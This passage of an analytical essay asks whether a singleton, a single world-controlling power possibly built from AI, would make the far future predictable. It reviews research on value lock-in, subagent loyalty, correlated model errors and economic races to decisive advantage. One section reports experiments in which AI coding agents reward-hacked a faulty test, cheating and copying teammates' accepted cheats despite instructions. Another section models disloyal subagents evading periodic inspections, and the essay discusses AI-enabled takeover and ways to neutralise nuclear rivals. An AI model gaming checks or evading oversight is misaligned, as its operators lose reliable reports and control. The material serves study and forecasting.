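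Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it helps with prediction. It is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, controlling a bank is more useful than controlling a laboratory to someone who needs money, but less useful to someone who needs a vaccine. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who controlled the whole world would have both the bank and the laboratory, so there would be no need to compare them.

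The convergence argument is therefore most reliable for an agent that is about to become a singleton. It becomes less informative once the agent succeeds, because knowing that the agent keeps its options open isn't enough to predict which one it will finally take. In the small tree, we can be 75% sure that the agent will stay on, but if it does, B, C and D are equally likely. If those endings use very different amounts of energy, a forecaster still needs to know the agent's goal to predict energy use.

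### When goals stop changing

A forecaster who knew the goal might see much further ahead than anyone can today. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what human minds do) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly. Institutions built from such AI could then pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

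Human institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. Digital minds need not die, and an institution could keep exact copies of its original members, consult them about unforeseen cases and replace any official whose values had changed. It could also protect its records by comparing copies. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, and that the institution always restores the majority value. The majority is wrong about three times in a million with three copies, and about once in eight trillion with nine.

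These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, and comparing the copies won't reveal a design flaw that all nine share. Outsiders could also overthrow the institution. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could defend itself if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means. They argue only that lock-in is possible, not that it will happen.

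If a singleton's goals are locked in, forecasters can no longer average over successive rulers, but information about its goals becomes far more valuable. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new singleton is equally likely to want to use the stars or to leave them alone, and then sees it begin to dismantle several stars for fuel. That observation helps predict the next million years if the singleton's goals can't change, but it would soon be out of date if a new ruler with different goals took over every century.

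A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compares predicting goal-directed behaviour to predicting the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature will stay close to 20°C as long as the system works and nobody changes the setting. A lasting singleton would make the features of the world it cared about similarly steady, though other features could still vary a great deal. If its permanent goal were to hold a fair election every four years, a forecaster could expect an election a million years from now but could not predict the winner.

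## Would a singleton behave as one agent on the inside?

A singleton that permanently holds fair elections would still contain voters, candidates and parties, and a forecaster could study them as a population. This suggests another reply to the objection, which is that the independent agents required for aggregate forecasting might survive a takeover inside the singleton.

Bostrom writes that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. If a superintelligent machine were in charge, its subjects might hardly notice it in daily life, because it could limit itself to guaranteeing security and enforcing a few background rules. It might increase its internal diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary whatever scores best. Bostrom also warns against assuming that it would have the faults of a large human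 bureaucracy, such as rigidity or micromanagement. Whether a forecaster can use these inner agents depends on why they exist and how much control the top level has over them.

### Copies, deputies and distance

Even a singleton with one goal would probably have parts that make decisions separately. One reason is that it can run many copies of itself at once. If it uses a billion copies to supervise a billion factories, the copies start to differ as soon as they begin work, because each monitors a different factory.

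Another reason is delegation. A subagent, meaning a part of a larger agent that makes its own decisions, is useful when it knows things that its principal (the agent it acts for) does not. A dispatcher directing every car in a city may not know that a tree has fallen across a side street, so it makes sense to let drivers choose their own routes. But the dispatcher then can't easily tell a driver who detoured to avoid a tree from one who detoured to run a personal errand. If checking every decision took no effort, there would be much less reason to delegate.

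Distance forces a singleton to delegate, even if it would rather not. A message across the Milky Way and its reply take 200,000 years or more, so a colony on the far side has to decide nearly everything for itself. For fast minds, delays matter over much shorter distances. To a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human, the 2.5 seconds it takes to get a reply from the Moon would feel like 29 days. Even a signal sent once around the Earth at the speed of light would seem to take a day and a half. A singleton made of such machines might have to govern one planet much as empires governed in the age of sail, by letting local officials act without waiting for instructions and report afterward.

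### Does a system without rivals rot?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether such a large structure would keep working. Many large systems decay with age. Programmers add features to software haphazardly, so once separate parts come to depend on each other and each further change gets harder. Tidying up helps for a while, but the owners eventually replace almost every large program with one written from scratch. Legal systems become tangled similarly, although someone occasionally simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than younger ones, and empires rise and fall.

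Other systems keep improving. The Earth's biosphere has slowly accumulated innovations, even though its organisms age and die. Industries with many different firms also tend to keep innovating, but industries innovate much less when a few firms dominate or strict regulation coordinates them worldwide, as in nuclear power. Hanson leaves open which kind of system a global government would be, and wonders whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

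Rot would help a forecaster because it is a regularity that needs only one agent. Someone who knew that ruling structures stiffen with age could predict slower growth and fewer inventions without knowing what the ruler wanted. But most of Hanson's examples decayed among rivals, which limited how long the decay could last. Bostrom lists several things that currently protect the world from a failing state: its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and the success of other societies may inspire reformers. None of these would work against a bad singleton, though a good one might maintain a variety of societies to reduce the danger. A singleton could therefore stagnate for much longer than any firm or empire has, and history is a poor guide to when it would collapse.

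A singleton might not rot at all. Hanson had suggested that a world government could avoid collapse by adopting futarchy, his proposal to choose policies by betting on how well they would achieve agreed goals. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

### A billion copies of one loyal official

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of a brain emulation could cooperate far more closely than people do. By a superorganism he means a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its leaders could put one emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, observe its software directly, and save it once they trusted it. They could then make billions of copies, perhaps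 as many as there are other residents, to staff an army, a police force and a civil service. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, which would leave little time for its values to change.

People might be willing to live as copies that are deleted after a day's work. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out.

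Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms. They could save a worker's state when it is most alert and run a fresh copy for every short task. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let them outbid more self-interested emulations. They would also be more dangerous in war, because they could replace their losses with new copies. A superorganism could therefore accept a first strike that destroyed its enemy but killed 90% of its own population, which would horrify self-interested citizens. Rival superorganisms could make peace by forming joint inspection teams and regularly resetting the inspectors so that they took no secrets home. Shulman thinks such agreements could eventually produce a singleton, if emulations reach them before spreading too far through space. If he is right, selection between superorganisms would lead to a singleton with very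 little selection inside it.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organisations have both achieved strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones. Values are better integrated within a brain than within a species, and within a team than within a nation. He suspected that Shulman was thinking of values as a file small enough for every part of a mind to store easily. If values are instead mixed in with everything else a mind has learned, parts that adapt to different local conditions may also come to want different things, and detecting this could take a lot of resources. Resetting copies would erase what they learned at work. If they are instead left to adapt to different jobs, merging them back into a single mind that can do all the jobs equally well may be impossible. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits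 with fewer resources.

Forgetting is an especially serious drawback for subagents, since a deputy is useful because of what it knows. But Hanson's argument is mainly about which organisations would win a competition. A singleton has no rivals to outcompete it if it is inefficient, so it could choose Shulman's obedient officials and accept slower innovation.

### One cheat among 256 agents

AI agents already work in large groups, and the groups can behave in ways you wouldn't expect from watching one agent work alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which ran on the same OpenAI model. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions before running the experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not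 to write code that just returned the expected answer, and to report a task they couldn't complete.

Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an automatic check accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each round, every agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels showing whether the check had accepted it. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the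 share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

This is the kind of regularity a forecaster would need. Someone who knew how readily agents copied their neighbours could estimate how far cheating would spread without predicting what any particular agent would do. The cheating emerged among copies of a single model, even though all of them had instructions that forbade it.

But whoever runs the agents can easily change this pattern. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they were not told this and had an empty record. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Choosing another model could make an even larger difference, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty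 test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Some measures against cheating worked less well than a group's operators might hope. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start spreading in other settings.

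### Does one model want one thing?

Copies are unlikely to act as one agent if the model they share has no consistent aims. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) tested 23 language models by asking them to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and asked each question repeatedly and in both orders. They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model prefers the outcome with the higher number. No such function fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

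The largest models also gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when they could reply freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. More capable models had more similar utilities, perhaps because their training data overlapped.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that such preferences may have little influence on how well a model works. They applied the same method to seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Each of 8,400 pairs contained one piece written for an outcome the model ranked high and one written for an outcome it ranked low. Blind AI judges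 preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since pieces written after an added plea to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. A forecaster who knew only a model's stated preferences would therefore have predicted its effort badly.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency by dividing models' errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts. They gave several models science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance.

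Within one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

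*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error that comes from variance doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent while making very few mistakes, and a rock, which always does the same thing, would count as extremely coherent. The objection seems right about what the measure can show, and it matters a great deal for a superintelligence, because one could be inconsistent in its rare failures and still carry out its plans. Hägele and colleagues also worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a very capable model towards the wrong objective.

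The two main findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers before they fitted a utility function, which removes much of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured. A singleton could do the same by asking many copies of itself and averaging their answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. A large group of copies could therefore behave more like a single agent than any one copy does. This works less well for actions that nobody can undo, such as demolishing a building, because one copy may act before the others can outvote it.

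### Thirty copies that are worth one

The same result counts against using averaging to forecast a singleton, because copies share their bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of the error is shared in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). They gave 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that people can usually only estimate, collected 2.5 million answers, and combined the answers of teams with up to 30 copies of one model. A team of 30 would have reduced the error by 74–79% if the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, but the actual reduction was typically 1.7%.

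About 90% of the variation in error came from mistakes that all copies of a model made on the same question. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and a million copies with the same correlation would be too. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the shared error unchanged. The models were fairly small and answered one kind of question, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger systems.

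A singleton could use subagents with different designs, but they might still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

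Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

Errors that agents share don't cancel out, however many agents there are. Knowing that a singleton has a trillion parts therefore helps a forecaster little if nobody knows what those parts have in common.

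### Can it redesign its parts?

A superintelligence could change its subagents in ways that today's models can't. It could use hidden tests, remove rejected cheats from shared records, or replace a model that cheats with one that doesn't. We can therefore infer very little about a singleton from figures such as the 44% in Vaid's networks, because they depend on the model and the wording of its instructions, and a singleton could change both.

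The arithmetic of shared errors applies to any mind, however intelligent, although a superintelligence's errors might be much smaller. Shared errors also make self-inspection harder. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. A singleton that uses copies of itself to inspect other copies could miss mistakes in the same way. It could use inspectors of a different design, but it would then have to trust minds less like its own.

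Inspection would also have to improve as the singleton's parts did. A better mind can examine its parts more thoroughly, but those parts may also be better minds, with more complicated knowledge and more ways to conceal what they are doing. Experiments on present models can't show whether inspection would improve faster than the parts became harder to inspect. A singleton that kept Shulman's saved states would have an easier task, because it could return a suspicious subagent to an earlier version without understanding what had gone wrong. A superintelligent singleton would probably control its parts much more closely than any government controls its officials, but with looser control over parts that must learn new things or work far away.

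### Competition it permits and competition it can't stop

Regularities inside a singleton help an outside forecaster only if the top level can't override them or doesn't want to. For example, a singleton might let its subagents buy and sell computing time because prices show where computers are most useful. A forecaster could predict those prices from supply and demand, but only until the singleton decided to ration computing time. Predictions based on how evolutionary algorithms behave could fail for the same reason, since the singleton chooses what counts as a high score.

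If a singleton permits some competition, as Assadi thinks a world government might, a forecaster can still base predictions on it. But those predictions depend on why the singleton permits it, so the forecaster first has to learn something about the singleton's goals. If it has locked in a rule that markets must stay open, a forecast based on market competition could remain useful for a very long time.

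Competition that the singleton can't stop would let a forecaster use selection without knowing the ruler's goals. For example, a few subagents might secretly divert resources into copying themselves, so that their numbers grow 5% a year faster than those of loyal subagents. From time to time, the singleton inspects everyone and catches 99% of the disloyal ones. The remaining 1% take about 94 years to regain their former share. If the singleton inspects more often than that, the disloyal subagents gradually disappear. If it inspects less often, they eventually take over, even though each inspection catches nearly all of them. While they are still a small minority, the longest safe interval between inspections is

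years between inspections = ln(1/m) / ln(1 + g)

where m is the share of disloyal subagents that an inspection misses and g is their yearly growth advantage. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Growth advantage per year | Misses 1 in 100 | Misses 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 years | 1,388 years |
| 5% | 94 years | 283 years |
| 100% | 6.6 years | 20 years |

Making inspections miss only one ten-thousandth as many disloyal subagents just triples the safe interval between inspections, so frequent inspections can be more effective than very thorough ones. Shulman's officials would have almost no time to compete, because fresh copies replace them after a short period of work. Earth might also be able to police a colony at Proxima Centauri, where a reply takes 8.4 years, unless disloyalty spread extremely fast. It couldn't directly police the far side of the Milky Way, so it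 would have to rely on local inspectors, who would be subagents and might become disloyal themselves.

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton that couldn't stop its subagents from competing for energy and territory would have lost effective control over its domain and would no longer be a singleton. Competition that a singleton can't stop may still shape smaller matters, such as which songs its citizens sing or how often they steal a few minutes of computing time. Selection could help to forecast those, but a forecaster would need some reason to think the singleton was losing control before using selection to forecast the world's energy use or the number of minds in it.

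## How likely is one decisive power rather than several?

How well a singleton controls its parts matters only if a singleton forms. The objection's first two premises are that superintelligence gives one system or group a decisive lead, and that the holder uses this lead to take lasting control. Either premise could be false. A lead might shrink before it becomes decisive, and even a very rich country might be unable to disarm its rivals.

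*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements by what the experts expect AI to do to the world. Supporters of what the paper calls the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which the quality of the best available AI would determine how fast research progresses. A developer with even a small lead would then keep pulling further ahead, and could eventually design weapons nobody else could defend against. Other experts expect AI to replace much human work without letting anyone prevail over everyone else. The paper adds that many experts hedge between these positions. Much of the disagreement is about whether small leads grow, and some simple models of growth help show what that depends on.

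### From two to one to fifty to one

Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the others depends on growth speeding up as output rises. Advanced AI could bring this about because a country could turn its output into more AI labour, which would produce more output, and so on. The essay uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries that don't trade start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger one initially grows by 2% a year and the smaller one by 1%.

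| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. It shows the direction of events, not their dates. For one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output, economies would have to start doubling every couple of years or faster. Forethought thinks mature technology might allow doublings within weeks.

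The smaller country is always exactly 50 years behind. It reaches an output of 2 in year 50, where the larger country began, and an output of 10 in year 90, which the larger country reached in year 40. The ratio between their outputs grows because 50 years of progress multiplies output by a larger and larger factor. A rival that can shorten the delay therefore doesn't have to match the leader's growth by its own efforts.

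### Trade, chips and copying

The equation assumes that countries don't trade with each other. Once trade is included, a leader needs more than half of world output, and the United States has only about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison only makes sense for the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter would be more than total world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

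Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to make them. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of the world economy unchanged. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months for an economy that doubled every year and seven weeks for one that doubled every month. A leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. Forethought is not convinced that dependence on foreign suppliers would stop a determined country.

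Copying is a more serious problem for the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors who can use the leader's AI can also train their own on its answers, and they can copy the leader's robots by buying them and taking them apart.

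The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American system might show workers in Germany how to convert their factory to make robots, which would then build more robots there. Forethought expects most manufacturing after the arrival of human-level AI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

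A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many of these sales, even though they would make the country richer. It might do so after a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the state and the economy. The United States and its allies might also extend their current controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a China-led bloc might do the same to them. Forethought is unsure whether copying would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

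Would-be leaders might also worry about setting a precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on through groups of 14, 8, 5 and 3 until only two people were left, neither with a majority. Anyone invited to join the first bloc has reason to fear being excluded from a later one. Forethought doubts that this fear would deter a single country, because its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. It also doubts that the fear would deter a bloc united by an ideology if no smaller faction within the bloc had a comparable bond of its own.

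### Two cars on a slip road

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that someone could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress was gradual and many projects took part. He asked readers to imagine the whole of 1939 Germany arriving in 1910, and thought it could have conquered the world. (One reader objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them.) If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.

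In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that he had made a big mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover ten a year, they are three years behind. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

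Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that set off three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead. The same is true in Forethought's equation, where the delay stays at 50 years. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

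The correction may go too far. A commenter asked whether the ability to win a war depends on ideas rather than on time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If 30 secret ideas are enough to disarm a rival, a four-month lead is enough too, as long as the leader acts within it. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The wind in his comparison is weaker for a project that produces much of the progress itself.

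He later used the difference in speed against Forethought's argument about copying. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed, he argued, and they will not do so 100 times faster just because a foreign country is progressing 100 times faster. If a company needs six months to copy a new robot, the faster country will by then have made 50 years' worth of normal progress. Human spies would also find less to steal once AIs were doing the research and no human knew the important details.

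Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay for Forethought, replied that rivals would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had in mind a country whose rivals have nothing comparable for several months. Davidson agreed that copying might then be too slow, but said that software progress might hit limits while factories and robots still needed years to build. Rivals would then have equally good AI and time to catch up. So they disagree mainly about how quickly superintelligence can be turned into physical industry. Kokotajlo thinks a leader might have more than half the world's useful physical capital within months, while Davidson thinks this could take years. Davidson also thinks companies such as ASML might demand a large share of the profits in return for their help.

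### Four thousand simulated races

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a race between a leading bloc and a follower. The model tracks the gaps in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Each gap can widen the others. Better AI has more uses, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware that allows still wider use. But the follower copies the leader's technology, and the leader gradually runs out of new places to use it.

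When hardware is plentiful and the leader's head start has ended, two equations describe the race:

yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

yearly change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

Here a and d are negative if each gap tends to close by itself, while b and c measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The follower catches up if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so each gap alone would shrink by about a fifth every year, and their product is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If b and c are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though each gap would have closed on its own.

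If a is positive, better AI directly speeds up AI improvement, which is an intelligence explosion. Since d is always negative in the simulations, a × d is then negative, and the follower can't catch up.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values, and with head starts of 3 to 24 months. Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the blocs converged in about 20–24% of runs. In 39–62% of runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

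These percentages are shares of the sampled assumptions and shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs included an intelligence explosion from the start. The upper end comes from an estimate that automated research could quadruple the pace of software progress, combined with the assumptions that half of this progress matters to the quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Sytsma chose the half and the quarter for simplicity. Nobody can say how many runs should have included an explosion without knowing whether the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up or a twentieth.

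In the published counts, 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap included an intelligence explosion. About 78% of runs with an explosion reached the gap, compared with about 5% of runs without one. Someone who accepts the rest of the model can use these rates to make a rough correction, replacing the five-eighths chance of an explosion with another figure.

| Runs with an intelligence explosion | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap |
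|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% (about what Sytsma assumed) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

So the simulation's result mostly reflects what the modeller believes about intelligence explosions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts on this question. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But the question was about the world as a whole, and progress could speed up that much in every country at once without opening a gap between them.

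Sytsma tested what would happen if the simulated follower acted once the leader was five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier worked better. A leader with a self-improving AI would therefore be hard to stop by economic means, at least for a follower that waited until the danger was obvious.

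The model leaves out much that could save or ruin either bloc, including a third country that might help the follower, war, and AI that escapes its owners' control. It also assumes that AI can do everything a human worker can. Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the ability or wish to rule. A country 100 times richer than its neighbour may still be unable to rule it if the neighbour has nuclear weapons.

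### The race at the end of 2026

Nobody had an obvious lead in late 2026. In September, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had clearly beaten Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on many tests. By November, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found the two companies' newest models roughly tied. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind.

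A lag of some months is short by the standards of the last century, but on Kokotajlo's original estimate, four months could be decisive if progress became 100 times faster. So a gap that looks like healthy competition now can later look like a decisive lead, even if neither side does anything to widen it.

Test results compare only the models that companies choose to release. A company could keep a much better one for its own research, as Kokotajlo expects a leader to do with its best systems. Tests also stop measuring a lead when everyone's scores approach the maximum. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so neither score can rise much further even if a successor is far better.

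In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the two discoveries were equally important. But it would be surprising for both companies to reach such results at about the same time if one were years ahead. Parallel discoveries close the gap between companies without spying or copying.

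This is better evidence against dominance by one company than against dominance by one country, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American. A government that took over both could end the competition between them without any change in the technology. It would combine their models, staff and computers, and would no longer have to worry about either company selling its technology to the other.

### From a lead to control

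A company with a monopoly on the best AI would still have to grow enormously to control nearly all of the world economy. Forethought supposes that such a company acquires $1 trillion worth of physical capital, such as machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital can build copies of itself, nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. A company that expected to lose its monopoly after nine months would need its capital to double every month. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrived, so nine doublings would take nine years. It later added that much faster doublings were more plausible after an explosion in software. Governments would also have to not intervene while the company gained more industrial power than any of them.

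Governments seem likely to try to stop a rival from becoming the single decisive power. Rendall and colleagues write that states have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that seems harmless. But either might take that risk if it could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Even then, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might fail to prevent a singleton.

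A leader that survived this period would still have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to make that possible. Amadori and colleagues list some of the means they have suggested, including missile defences built by robot factories, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, and enormous swarms of drones. Others worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Submarines can also get better at hiding, and a leader would have to find every one of them, because a few survivors would be enough for its rival to retaliate.

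Rendall and colleagues doubt that humans can settle the question, since we may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be confident either that Fearon's countermeasures would work or that they would fail.

A leader might avoid the problem by taking resources in space instead of invading its rivals. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would be vastly richer than all the others. But if a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the solar system, its lead would not grow. Forethought leaves open whether the first to arrive could take a larger share. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury suggests that it could, because most of the dismantling happens in the last four of 31 years. A rival that started five years later with identical machines would get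 less than half as much as the leader.

Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it has discovered nearly everything, its progress slows, the others catch up and its share falls again, unless it has claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime. In that case, its share stays at 90% even after the technology has spread to everyone. Physical limits on growth therefore help the followers only if some resources are still unclaimed when the leader reaches those limits.

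### Estimates of different things

Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, though he had no particular century in mind, and he counted peaceful world republics as well as conquests. Part of his evidence was a long trend towards larger organisations, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. If that trend continued far enough, it would end in a single organisation.

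The last step may differ from the earlier ones, because chiefdoms and nations often united against outsiders, and a whole world has no outsiders to unite against. Bostrom has another reason to expect unification, which is that only a singleton may be able to solve problems such as arms races. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that another catastrophe could speed up unification. He also expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and wider use of cryptography to make some centralised kinds harder. If AI keeps finding weaknesses in cryptography faster than people can replace it, cryptography will be less of an obstacle than he expected.

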